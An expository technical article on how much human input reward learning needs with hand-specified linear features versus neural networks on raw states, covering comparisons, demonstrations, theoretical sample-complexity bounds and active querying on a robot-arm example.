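# How much human input reward learning needs with hand-specified and with learned features

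## Reward features, raw states and how human input is counted

Reward learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what a person wants from that person's behaviour or judgements. These methods produce a numerical score, which a robot or a piece of software can then try to maximise. In older methods, a designer picks a few meaningful quantities beforehand, such as the distance between a robot's hand and a fragile object, and the program learns only how much each one matters. In newer methods, the program trains a neural network to compute the score from unprocessed measurements, so it also has to learn which quantities matter. The two approaches need very different amounts of human input, though the size of the difference depends on what counts as input.

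The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions. At each moment the world is in some state, and the agent takes an action that leads to a new state. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function gives a number for each step, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from one run, and a segment is a short stretch of a trajectory. The return is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory, often with later rewards counting for less.

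In a video game the score can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no such ready-made measure. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer could write a simple formula over the robot's sensors that roughly captures the task, but an agent that maximises the formula will often do something nobody wanted. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) treats the reward as something only the user knows, which differs between users and can change from one day to the next, so a designer could not specify it in advance.

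### A cup, a laptop and two kinds of reward

Suppose a robot arm carries a cup of coffee over a desk with a laptop on it. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, ran experiments on a seven-jointed arm in this setting. Three of their features will do as a running example: the height of the hand above the table, its horizontal distance from the laptop (which stops mattering beyond 0.3 metres), and the tilt of the cup. With hand-specified features like these, the usual reward is a weighted sum:

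r(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁ × height + w₂ × distance + w₃ × tilt

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, and w is the list of reward weights. The designer writes φ before anyone teaches the robot, so human input only has to determine the three weights in w.

The raw state of the same scene is a list of 27 numbers that give the x, y and z positions of the arm's joints and of the objects around it, and the rotation matrix of the hand. End-to-end reward learning trains a network r_θ(s) directly on this list, where θ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Bobu and colleagues used a network with two layers of 128 units for this, which has roughly 20,000 parameters. The list doesn't include the hand's distance from the laptop, so the network has to learn which combination of the hand's and the laptop's coordinates gives that distance, from human input that doesn't specify it.

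A short feature list leaves few weights to learn, but it limits which preferences the reward can express. If the person also minds how fast the cup moves past her face, no setting of the three weights can express that. A neural network over the same three features could not express it either, since, as Bobu and colleagues point out, the choice of features limits what a reward can represent however flexible the function on top of them. Their raw state also depends on human choices, because someone decides which 27 entries go into it. It already contains the positions of the objects, which in a kitchen a vision system would have to supply. Bobu and colleagues also found it surprisingly hard to train on positions and orientations together, because the two correlate in misleading ways, so they report results for one or the other.

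### Demonstrations, comparisons and corrections

People can teach either kind of reward in several ways, of which three are the most common in the literature. In a demonstration, the person performs the task, for instance by guiding the arm past the laptop by hand. In a comparison, she watches two trajectories or segments and picks the better one. In a correction, she changes the robot's motion while it runs, for instance by pushing the arm sideways as it heads over the keyboard.

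Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, model comparisons, demonstrations and corrections as choices from a set of options, where the person tends to choose options with higher reward. For a comparison, the set contains the two trajectories shown on the screen. For a demonstration, it contains every trajectory the person could have shown, and for a correction, every push the person could have given. A push is not itself a trajectory, so the method computes how it would bend the rest of the planned motion and treats the resulting trajectory as the person's choice.

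Some kinds of human input take more effort to give than others. Demonstrations are informative, but Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018) note in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* that it can be difficult to steer all the joints of an arm at once. People may also demonstrate the wrong thing. In earlier work on autonomous cars, participants thought they wanted a car that drove as they did but turned out to prefer a more defensive one. Comparisons are easier to answer but far less informative. Corrections come naturally to anyone standing next to the robot, but they are imprecise. A person who pushes the arm away from the laptop will probably tilt the cup a little too, and a learner that treats the whole push as intentional will infer that she likes tilted cups. Losey and colleagues call this unintended learning, and they restrict their update to the feature the person most probably meant to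 correct.

For comparisons, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

R(A) and R(B) are the rewards summed over the two segments. Christiano and colleagues compare the model to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins. If the summed rewards are equal, each segment has a 50% chance of being preferred. The segment with the higher reward has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and about a 95% chance if it is 3.

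Suppose a person's reward weights are −1 for height, 4 for distance from the laptop and −2 for tilt. Trajectory A swings wide of the laptop but rises on the way, and its feature totals are 2, 1.5 and 0.5. Trajectory B stays low and passes closer, with totals of 1, 1 and 0.5. A scores −2 + 6 − 1 = 3, and B scores −1 + 4 − 1 = 2. She picks A about 73% of the time and B otherwise, even though her weights stay the same. Her answer gives information about how she trades off distance against height, but it gives no information about tilt, because both trajectories have the same tilt total. For a linear reward, as Jeon and colleagues describe it, a noise-free comparison cuts the space of possible weights in half along a plane, and the two trajectories determine where the plane lies.

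Doubling all three weights would not change which trajectory is best, but it would raise the 73% to 88%. The size of the weights therefore also reflects how consistent the person is. Many papers represent consistency separately by multiplying the reward difference by a rationality coefficient β, which is high for a careful judge and zero for someone who answers at random. The model still predicts almost no errors when the difference is large, which underestimates how often people make mistakes. Christiano and colleagues allow for slips of attention by assuming that 10% of answers are coin flips, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

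The formula is the same wherever R comes from. A program can fit three weights or a whole network to the same set of answers, in both cases by adjusting parameters to make the observed answers as probable as possible. This shared method makes it meaningful to compare the two representations.

### Measuring success

Sample efficiency means how quickly a reward learner's error falls as it receives more human input. It can be plotted as a curve of some measure of success against the amount of input. A claim that a method "needs 100 comparisons" describes one point on that curve, where the method reaches a chosen threshold. If the curves of two methods cross, choosing a different threshold can reverse their order.

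The choice of performance measure for the vertical axis matters just as much. In simulation, Basu and colleagues tested whether it helps to ask people which feature drove their preference as well as which trajectory they preferred. They scored the same runs on four measures. The extra question had a very large effect on the probability that the learner assigned to the true weights (F = 374), but a much weaker, though still statistically significant, effect on the alignment between the learner's best guess and the true weights (F = 4.89, p = .02).

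When the teachers are human, researchers can always measure agreement on unseen comparisons, because this doesn't require knowing the true reward. They hold back some of the answers, fit the reward to the rest, and check how many of the held-back answers it predicts. Christiano and colleagues hold back a little over a third of the data for each network they fit. The highest achievable agreement can be well below 100%. If the two options in every test pair differ by about 1 in true reward and the person answers as the Bradley–Terry model describes, even the true reward would predict only 73% of her answers.

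An experimenter who knows the true reward can measure how far the learned reward is from it. For linear rewards, the angle between the learned and true weights is enough. For networks, Bobu and colleagues compare the outputs of the two rewards on 10,000 states from across the arm's reach, many of them far from the training data. They first rescale each reward to run from 0 to 1, because multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant does not change the robot's behaviour, but would count as error if raw values were compared.

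Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, extend this idea with a distance called EPIC. It ignores differences in scale, shift and "potential shaping". Shaping adds a term γh(s′) − h(s), which rewards the agent for entering promising states and penalises it for leaving them, without changing which policy is best. EPIC removes the shaping from both rewards, then measures how well they correlate. Gleave and colleagues prove that a small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent loses by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one, provided that the transitions used to measure the distance cover those the agent will meet. However, *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of this type is sound in a stricter sense, where a small distance must mean a small loss relative to the range of returns possible in that environment. *Reward Distance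 Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that exact computation is practical only in small environments, so larger ones need approximations.

The remaining measure is the return of the trained policy, which is the score the true reward gives to an agent trained on the learned one. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, divides this score by the return of an agent trained directly on the true reward, so 1 means the two agents did equally well. Of the measures, this is the closest to what a user cares about, but it can underrate a good reward if the reinforcement learning fails, and it can overrate a bad one. In an example from Gleave and colleagues, a user ranks three places A, B, C in that order, while the learned reward ranks them A, C, B. The agent goes to A and passes the test, but if A later becomes unreachable, it goes to C,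 the place the user likes least. With enough labels, Christiano and colleagues' agents even did slightly better on simulated robot tasks than agents trained on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit earlier for behaviour that usually led to success. A high return is thus weak evidence that the learner has recovered what the person wants.

### Three accounts

Published counts tend to mix three quantities: human input on the task at hand, earlier design work or data, and environment steps, meaning the time an agent spends acting in a simulator or in the world. The term "sample efficiency" adds to the confusion because in much of reinforcement learning it refers to environment steps, and an agent may need millions of these to learn a video game. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) avoids the ambiguity by using "feedback efficiency" for human labels. Here sample efficiency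 always refers to human input.

Hand-specified features reduce the human input needed during learning but require more design work beforehand. Bobu and colleagues describe writing a good feature as slow trial and error, and papers rarely report those hours alongside the number of comparisons. The work of preparing questions is easier to overlook. Basu and colleagues drew the questions for their driving study from a pool of 7,000, built from 19 "plausible" reward functions after they discarded candidates that, for instance, encouraged the car to crash. The learner therefore started with a good deal of information about driving that no participant had supplied.

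Deep methods can also reduce labelling by using more environment steps. PEBBLE is a method for deep preference-based reinforcement learning, which trains a reward network on comparisons and a policy on that reward, usually in alternation. Before any labelling, its agent explores without a task, so that the first clips a teacher sees show varied behaviour rather than random twitching. In a simulator this exchange is usually worthwhile, but the saving is limited. Christiano and colleagues estimated in 2017 that a day's training on an Atari game cost about $25 in computing, against about $36 for five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage. On a physical arm, the extra steps take real time and someone has to stand by.

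Human input is itself counted in units that are hard to compare. Christiano and colleagues showed people clips of one or two seconds, which took three to five seconds to judge. They collected around a hundred times as many comparisons as earlier studies that asked about whole trajectories, but used less than ten times as much human time. They also found that longer clips gave the learner more information per clip but less per frame. A demonstration is a different unit (those in Bobu and colleagues' experiments averaged 61 states), so ten demonstrations are not equivalent to ten comparisons. Minutes of a person's time would be a better measure, but many papers do not report them.

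### Answers from programs and answers from people

A large share of the published counts come from simulated teachers rather than people. A simulated teacher is a program that looks up the true reward of two segments and picks the one with the higher reward. In *B-Pref*, Lee and colleagues give two reasons for using one: it answers instantly, and the experimenter can score the result against the true reward, which she could not observe in a real person. They consider perfect answers unrealistic, so they also include flawed teachers. One draws its answers from the Bradley–Terry model, one flips 10% of its labels, and one gives more weight to the end of each segment. Others skip pairs in which neither segment is good, or label segments with similar rewards as equal. The algorithms they tested coped well with skipped and tied pairs but often did poorly when labels were wrong.

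*SPEAR* (2026) criticises many systems and benchmarks for still assuming an idealised scripted teacher, and *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still takes its simulated imperfect users from *B-Pref*.

How far off such counts are depends on the task. On Christiano and colleagues' simulated robots, human labels ranged from half as efficient as perfect ones to equally efficient, except on one task where people did better because they were told to favour a robot that stood upright. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an average score over seven datasets of 78.6 with a scripted teacher and 75.5 with human labels. On one simulated walking task, the score fell much further, from 108.1 to 90.8. So a count from a perfect teacher is probably an optimistic estimate of how many human labels are needed,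 though not a wildly optimistic one on many tasks.

A simulated teacher is given the true reward, but people may be judging something else, and no error rate captures this deeper difference. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes comparisons in which most of the five volunteers preferred the segment with the lower return because the higher-scoring motion looked clumsy. A benchmark would count those answers as mistakes, though they may be the most useful ones in the set.

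People's answers also depend on how the question is asked. When Basu and colleagues fitted the rationality coefficient to a few pilot users, it averaged 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when users also had to name the feature that mattered. By the Bradley–Terry formula, if two trajectories differ in reward by 1, users would pick the better one 83% of the time at the lower value and more than 99% of the time at the higher. Part of the gain may come from the choice of trajectories, since the second procedure chose pairs that differed in only a few features. Instructions also affect the answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) trained people to judge segments by a prescribed statistic. Training on regret, roughly how far a segment falls short of the best available behaviour, led to better learned rewards than a control condition. Training on the plain sum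 of rewards, the quantity in the formula above, led to comparatively poor ones.

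## Why fewer unknowns need fewer answers

A comparison has only two possible outcomes, so any learner needs a minimum number of comparisons, and that minimum rises with the number of quantities it has to find. The actual number needed is higher, largely because people's answers are noisy. Statistical theory can estimate how this number grows fairly precisely for linear rewards and less precisely for neural networks.

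### What one answer can carry

Suppose the designer of the coffee-carrying arm adds travel time as a fourth feature with a fixed weight of −1. This fixes the scale of the reward and leaves three free weights, on height, distance and tilt. The designer knows a plausible range for each weight and wants to narrow each one to the correct twentieth of its range, which gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 possible combinations. Twelve yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 4,096 combinations and thirteen can distinguish 8,192, so the designer needs at least thirteen answers, even if every answer is correct. Equivalently, each answer carries at most one bit and each weight requires log₂ 20 ≈ 4.3 bits, so three weights require about 13 bits.

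By the same count, 27 free weights take at least 117 answers. By comparison, doubling the precision from one part in 20 to one part in 40 adds only one bit per weight, or three answers for the three-weight reward.

A comparison gives a full bit of information only if the learner assigned both answers equal probability beforehand and the person never makes mistakes. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 73% accuracy for a reward difference of 1. At that accuracy, an answer carries at most 0.16 bits, so learning the three weights would take at least about 80 answers. For a reward difference of 3, the predicted accuracy is 95%, and the minimum falls to 18.

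A question with more possible answers can provide more information. Four trajectories have 24 possible rankings, so one ranking provides up to 4.6 bits. A graded answer could provide even more. If a person could report that she would choose A over B exactly 73% of the time, the learner could use the Bradley–Terry formula to calculate a reward difference of about 1. Each answer would then give one linear equation in the weights, and three suitable comparisons would determine three weights exactly. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses such graded comparisons. If the true reward is a linear combination of known properties, a relatively small number of them can in principle guarantee correct rewards for all trajectories. Without that assumption, the paper's result covers only the trajectories in the data.

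The minimum of 13 also assumes well-chosen questions. Suppose one unknown weight lies between 0 and 1, and each noiseless comparison shows whether it is above or below a threshold. A learner that always places the threshold at the midpoint of the remaining interval halves that interval each time, so it reaches a precision of one part in 1,000 after 10 answers. Random thresholds mostly fall where the answer is already known. After n of them, the remaining interval has an average width of about 2/(n + 1), so the same precision takes about 2,000 answers. The number of answers needed grows only with the logarithm of the precision when thresholds are well chosen, but in proportion to the precision when they are random.

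Noise removes most of this advantage. As the threshold approaches the true weight, the two trajectories become nearly equal in reward and the answers become almost random. The error then shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of answers, so halving it takes four times as many. Active query selection can still reduce the number of answers needed, but it can't make that number grow only logarithmically with precision, as it does without noise.

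### The cost of each extra weight

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, analyse noisy comparisons when the reward is linear in d known features. The learner collects n answers that follow the Bradley–Terry model and chooses the weights ŵ that make those answers most probable. With probability at least 1 − δ, the squared error satisfies

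‖ŵ − w‖²_Σ ≤ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / n

Here w stands for the true weights, and C depends on how large the rewards can be. The subscript Σ means that the comparisons in the data determine how much each error counts:

‖ŵ − w‖²_Σ = average over the n comparisons of [(ŵ − w)·(φ(A) − φ(B))]²

So the bound limits the error in predicted reward differences, averaged over the pairs the person actually saw.

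Suppose the list grows from 3 features to 27. At 95% confidence, log(1/δ) is about 3, so keeping the same bound on the squared error takes (27 + 3)/(3 + 3) = 5 times as many comparisons. If the log(1/δ) term were negligible, it would take 27/3 = 9 times as many, so the term matters when d is small.

The ninefold increase also reflects only the larger number of weights, because all 27 unknowns here are weights on given features. End-to-end learning is harder. The hand's distance from the laptop, for example, is not a weighted sum of the raw coordinates, so a linear reward over those coordinates could not represent it with any amount of data.

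A small bound on the error in the data-weighted Σ norm is useful only if the comparisons vary in the directions that matter for the robot's behaviour. In the earlier example, trajectory A exceeded trajectory B by 1 in height and 0.5 in distance, and the two had equal tilt. If every comparison had these feature differences, the answers would show only that w₁ + 0.5w₂ = 1. The true weights (−1, 4, −2) satisfy this equation, but so do (0, 2, 5), which would have zero error in the Σ norm even though they would reward the robot for tipping the cup.

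Zhu and colleagues express this as a coverage condition. Roughly, the feature values of the best policy must lie in directions along which the comparisons varied enough. Even then, a policy that maximises reward under the most probable weights can do badly. In a four-option problem they construct, such a policy loses at least 0.1 in expected reward however many comparisons the learner collects. This happens because the fit can overestimate the rewards of options that rarely appear in the data. A pessimistic version scores each policy by its lowest value under any plausible weights, and its loss shrinks as √(d/n) under the coverage condition. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor, so worst-case loss must grow with d.

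The constant C also depends on the size of the reward. In the full theorem, the squared error contains a factor of (2 + e^M + e^−M)², where M is an upper limit on the size of the reward. This factor is about 26 for M = 1, 490 for M = 3 and 22,600 for M = 5. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) also reports that fitting Bradley–Terry rewards by maximum likelihood can take an amount of data that grows exponentially with the largest reward.

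Larger reward differences produce more consistent answers. These answers show which trajectory is better, but give little information about how much better it is. A person who picks A every time might value it 5 more than B or 10 more, and the fit has to estimate that difference.

Choosing the best behaviour can depend on how much better one outcome is than another. Suppose one route always passes the laptop at a moderate distance, while a second passes wide of it half the time and brushes the keyboard the other half. Error-free comparisons would show that passing wide is better than passing at a moderate distance, which is better than brushing the keyboard, but not which route is better overall. If the person picks wide over moderate only 60% of the time, but moderate over brushing 99% of the time, the learner can infer that the second gap is much larger and choose the first route. Wang,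 Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove more generally that noiseless comparisons can leave the best policy undetermined. A moderate amount of noise therefore helps, provided the learner knows how the noise depends on the reward difference.

### How many questions a good policy takes

Some theoretical work studies how many human answers a learner needs to find a good policy, a quantity called query complexity. Its most useful result for this comparison is that the number of human answers needed can be separate from the number of environment steps needed.

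Wang and colleagues' method keeps every reward function that fits the answers so far. When the reinforcement learning algorithm needs a reward for a trajectory, the method supplies it if the remaining candidates nearly agree. Otherwise a person compares the trajectory several times with a fixed reference trajectory, and the method removes candidates that fit the answers badly. The number of questions depends on the complexity of the reward class, the required accuracy and the noise in the answers, and doesn't grow with the number of steps the agent takes.

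Wang and colleagues measure this complexity with the eluder dimension, which is roughly the length of the longest list of inputs in which the reward at each input can't be determined from the rewards at the earlier inputs. If a reward is linear in three features, its values at three linearly independent points determine its value everywhere else. For linear rewards over d features, the eluder dimension is d, up to logarithmic factors.

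*Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2024) describes an algorithm that collects all its trajectories before a person compares any of them. The algorithm first learns how the environment responds to actions. It then repeatedly picks two policies whose expected features differ in a direction that earlier pairs covered poorly, and runs both. For a linear reward, the number of comparisons that suffices grows as d²/ε², where ε is the acceptable loss in return. Because the algorithm selects trajectories without using the reward, the same trajectories can be used to learn many different rewards.

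The square of d appears partly because behaviour depends on how well the comparisons cover the d directions. Even in the best-designed set, each direction gets only a share of the comparisons, so the uncertainty about a single policy's return can be about √d times the average error in Zhu and colleagues' bound. To compensate, the learner needs d times as many comparisons, so the number needed grows with d² instead of d.

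In *Making RL with Preference-Based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* (Wu and Sun, 2023), the agent asks for comparisons as it learns. It draws two plausible rewards at random and asks only if they differ by more than a threshold ε in how they compare the two latest trajectories. The bound on the number of questions grows as d⁴/ε². Asking fewer questions can mean more regret, the total return the agent loses while it learns. For regret over T rounds to grow no faster than T^(1−b), the number of questions must grow as T^(2b) in the worst case. Keeping regret on the order of √T, for example, takes on the order of T questions.

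When the number of features d rises from 3 to 27, a bound on the number of answers rises by a factor of 9 if it grows with d, 81 if it grows with d², and 6,561 if it grows with d⁴. The three bounds concern different goals, and Wu and Sun acknowledge that the dependence on d in theirs may be loose, so the last figure is not a reliable forecast.

### What demonstrations determine

A demonstration is a choice from far more than two options, so it can provide many bits of information. Choosing one path out of 1,000 distinguishable ones provides up to about 10 bits. But repeated demonstrations of the same task may provide much the same information each time.

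Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that an expert tries to maximise a weighted sum of known features. Their algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, although the algorithm may never recover that reward. This is possible because the expected return is the sum of each feature's expected total multiplied by its weight. If the robot's average totals for height, distance and tilt match the person's, the robot earns the same average return as the person, whatever the weights are.

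The number of demonstrations then depends on how quickly the person's average totals become reliable. Suppose each of k feature totals lies between 0 and 1, and the squares of the weights sum to at most 1. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent observations is likely to stray from its true mean. Applied to all k averages at once, it gives a sufficient number of demonstrations m:

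m ≥ k × ln(2k/δ) / (2ε²)

With this many demonstrations, the estimate of the person's expected return is within ε of the true value for every allowed set of weights, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of demonstrations needed grows slightly faster than the number of features. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, 3 features require about 720 demonstrations and 27 require about 9,400.

Few people would demonstrate a cup-carrying task 720 times. The figure is high because the inequality allows for a demonstrator whose totals vary anywhere between 0 and 1 from one run to the next. If a person carries the cup similarly each time, the averages settle after a few runs. The growth with k also depends on the assumption about the weights. If their absolute values, rather than their squares, sum to at most 1, the leading factor of k disappears, and the counts become about 240 and 350.

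Matching someone's performance is easier than finding out what she wants, because many rewards are consistent with the same behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises the full set of rewards under which a given policy is optimal. The set always includes the all-zero reward, for which every policy is optimal. It also includes every positive multiple of the true reward and every version of that reward with potential-based shaping added.

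These examples are harmless or easy to rule out, but others cause problems in new situations. If all the demonstrations stay more than 0.3 metres from the laptop, where the distance feature is constant, a weight of 4 on distance and a weight of 40 may explain them equally well. If the cup always stays level, any large enough penalty on tilt will also fit. On a crowded desk, where the robot has to either tilt the cup or pass close to the laptop, the best action depends on which of these rewards the robot uses. More demonstrations on the empty desk would not show which reward is correct.

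A comparison can show the person trajectories she would never demonstrate, such as one that tilts the cup and one that brushes past the laptop. Her answers give direct evidence about the missing trade-off. Wang and colleagues note that even with Bradley–Terry answers and enough coverage, comparisons determine the reward only up to an added constant.

### When the unknown is a function

A network trained on raw states has to learn an entire function, and there is no obvious way to count the unknowns in a function. Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*, prove an error bound that handles this by splitting the error into two parts:

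error in fit ≤ 2 × estimation error + approximation error

The left side measures how much less probable the learned reward makes new answers than the true reward does. The estimation error arises because a poor reward can fit a limited number of comparisons well, and a larger network can express more functions for which this can happen. The approximation error is the gap between the true reward and the best function the network can express, and it falls as the network grows. Luo and colleagues choose a network size that balances the two errors, with a depth that increases with the amount of data.

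The resulting squared error, apart from constants and logarithms, shrinks with the number of comparisons N as

N^(−q / (d + 2q))

Here d is the number of inputs to the network, and q measures the smoothness of the true reward, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. When the reward is smooth, the learner can use an answer about one state to estimate the reward in nearby states. But the number of neighbourhoods grows quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of 3 inputs into 10 intervals gives 1,000 cells, while doing the same for 27 inputs gives 10²⁷. No one could label a state in each of those 10²⁷ cells, so the learner has to rely on the reward varying smoothly over large regions.

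The table applies the two bounds to one question: by what factor must the number of comparisons grow to halve the squared error?

| Reward | Smoothness q | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, any number of given features | – | 2 |
| Network with 3 inputs | 2 | 11 |
| Network with 7 inputs | 2 | 45 |
| Network with 27 inputs | 2 | 46,000 |
| Network with 27 inputs | 27 | 8 |

Adding features to a linear reward raises the number of comparisons needed but doesn't change the rate of improvement. For a general smooth reward, adding inputs slows improvement unless the reward is correspondingly smoother. The laptop feature has a kink at 0.3 metres, so its smoothness is strictly only 1, which would make the factor for 27 inputs even larger.

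The factor of 46,000 almost certainly overstates the difficulty of learning the coffee task. In ordinary regression, where the learner observes noisy values of the function directly, the best possible exponent is twice as large, which would reduce the factor to about 215. The 27 raw numbers are also far from independent. Seven joint angles determine all the positions of the arm and the orientation of the hand, so if the objects stay still, the raw states lie on a surface with at most seven dimensions. For ordinary regression, theorists have proved rates that depend on the dimension of such a surface rather than on the number of inputs. Luo and colleagues' bound doesn't use this structure or the fact that the person cares about only three simple functions of the state.

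The learner doesn't need to determine each of the network's parameters. The network in Bobu and colleagues' experiments has roughly 20,000, and determining them all at 4.3 bits each would take at least 86,000 answers. But swapping two hidden units along with their connections changes the parameters and leaves the function the same, and many other settings give nearly identical rewards on every state the robot will visit.

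Luo and colleagues generated comparisons from a wavy reward function of 10 inputs and trained networks with 64 to about 20 million parameters on 16,384 comparisons each. As the networks grew, the loss from choosing the wrong action fell, stayed low and nearly constant across a broad range of sizes, and then rose once estimation error dominated.

Parameter counts can also understate how much data a model needs. A sine wave with adjustable frequency has one parameter, but with a high enough frequency it can fit any pattern of positive and negative labels on an arbitrarily large set of suitably placed points. The amount of data needed depends on how many meaningfully different functions the model can produce, which measures like the eluder dimension are meant to capture. Wu and Sun list linear functions, generalised linear models and certain kernel methods as classes with a small eluder dimension,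 but not general neural networks.

Luo and colleagues also show how clear preferences reduce the need for data. Their margin condition requires that in most states the best action beats each alternative with a probability well above one half. A parameter α between 0 and 1 expresses how strongly this holds, and the expected loss from the chosen actions is at most proportional to

(squared error)^(1 / (3 − 2α))

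If the best action is far ahead of the others, even a fairly inaccurate learned reward ranks it first. Without such a margin (α = 0), cutting the guaranteed loss to a tenth takes a 1,000-fold reduction in squared error. The required reduction falls to 100-fold at α = 0.5 and to about tenfold as α approaches 1. The result doesn't depend on how the learner represents the reward, so it helps hand-specified features as much as networks.

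The guarantee covers a simpler setting than most robot learning. People compare single actions from a finite set rather than trajectories. The guarantee also assumes that every pair of actions appears often enough in the data and that training finds the network that best fits the answers.

### Picking the best option before knowing the reward

Most of these results are upper bounds for the worst case. They give a number of answers that is enough for every problem in some class, and an easy problem may need far fewer. Their constants are either unspecified or too loose to predict how many answers a particular robot would need. The results are more informative about how that number changes with the number of features or inputs.

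A robot often needs only to choose the right action, which can take far fewer answers than estimating the reward precisely. Suppose two routes differ in reward by 1, and a person who compares them repeatedly picks the better one 73% of the time. After 11 answers, the probability that the majority favours the wrong route is about 5%. After 51, it is about 1 in 4,500, but the estimated reward difference still has a standard error of about 0.3, or 30% of the true difference.

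Chen and Tan (2024), in *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, prove this for linear rewards in general. Their algorithm converts the observed win rates into estimated reward differences, then combines them to estimate the difference between any two actions with as little variance as possible. For large enough n, the expected loss is at most

exp(−n / (C × H))

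where C is a constant and H measures the difficulty of the particular problem. H increases when the comparisons cover the relevant features poorly, and it is inversely proportional to the square of the reward gap between the best action and its rival. Halving the gap therefore quadruples the number of comparisons needed. Chen and Tan also prove a matching lower bound for a broad set of problems, so no algorithm can improve on this dependence on H across the board.

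The exponential result is compatible with the √(d/n) bound of Zhu and colleagues. For any fixed number of comparisons, some problem has two best actions that are too close for the data to separate. The worst-case bound has to cover that problem, whereas Chen and Tan hold the problem fixed and let the data grow. In practice, the worst case matters less when near-ties are rare or when the person doesn't mind which of two similar options she gets.

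A similar argument applies to ranking many pairs of trajectories. A learned reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error on the reward difference is smaller than the true difference. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) uses this to bound ranking accuracy. Suppose 90% of test pairs differ in true reward by at least 0.5, and the mean squared error on the differences is 0.01. At most 0.01/0.5² = 4% of pairs can have an error of 0.5 or more, so the learned reward orders at least 86% of pairs correctly. The upper bound on the squared error is higher when the reward class is more complex or when few chains of comparisons link one group of options to another.

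A learner can fail at even the easier goal of picking the best action if its data lacks coverage. Chen and Tan prove that if the feature differences in the data don't span those between the available actions, no algorithm can drive its loss to zero on every such problem, however many comparisons the person answers.

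## Learning a few weights from comparisons, corrections and demonstrations

In theory, learning the weights of three or four features can take anywhere from about a dozen comparisons to several hundred, depending on how consistently the person answers and how well the robot chooses its questions. Experiments on simulated and physical robots narrow this range. Many use a method that Dorsa Sadigh and three colleagues published in 2017, in which the robot tracks which reward weights are still plausible and picks each new question based on the earlier answers.

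### One round of the loop

Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, describe each round in detail. The robot starts with a belief, which is a probability distribution over all weight vectors whose squared entries sum to at most 1. After a few answers this distribution has no simple formula, so the robot represents it with 1,000 samples. It draws them with a Metropolis algorithm, a random walk through the space of weights that spends most of its time where the weights are most probable. The robot then searches for a useful pair of trajectories, shows them to the person and records her choice. Bayes' rule turns her answer into a new belief:

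new belief in w ∝ old belief in w × P(answer given w)

The last factor comes from the Bradley–Terry model.

Four samples are enough to work through an update by hand. In the coffee example, trajectory A was 1 higher than trajectory B on the height feature and 0.5 higher on distance from the laptop. Tilt was the same for both, so only the weights on height and distance matter. Suppose the robot considers four pairs of these weights and gives each a probability of 25%. Of these, (−1, 4) is the true pair.

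| Weights (height, distance) | Reward of A minus B | Chance she picks A | Belief after she picks A | Belief after a second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 8) | 3 | 95% | 48% | 23% |
| (−1, 4) | 1 | 73% | 37% | 48% |
| (−2, 2) | −1 | 27% | 13% | 24% |
| (−4, 2) | −3 | 5% | 2% | 4% |

The fourth column is each 25% multiplied by the chance in the third column, with the results rescaled to sum to 100%. After this answer, the two candidates with little weight on distance have lost most of their probability, but (−1, 8) is now more probable than the true weights.

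The robot's next question should separate (−1, 8) from (−1, 4). Trajectory C has 0.5 more distance than trajectory D but also 3 more height, so C is better by 1 under (−1, 8) and D is better by 1 under (−1, 4). She picks D, and the true weights, (−1, 4), become the most probable. The probability of (−2, 2) also recovers, from 13% to 24%, because under those weights she was almost certain to pick D. Noisy answers never rule a candidate out completely, so the robot can recover from a mistaken answer, but only with further answers.

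### Questions that people can answer

The 2017 method measures how useful a question is by how much probability an answer would remove, a criterion called volume removal. In the first update above, the four products sum to 0.5 before rescaling, so the answer removed half of the total. Bıyık and Sadigh's version considers both possible answers and picks the pair of trajectories for which the smaller of the two amounts removed is largest, so that either answer removes a lot.

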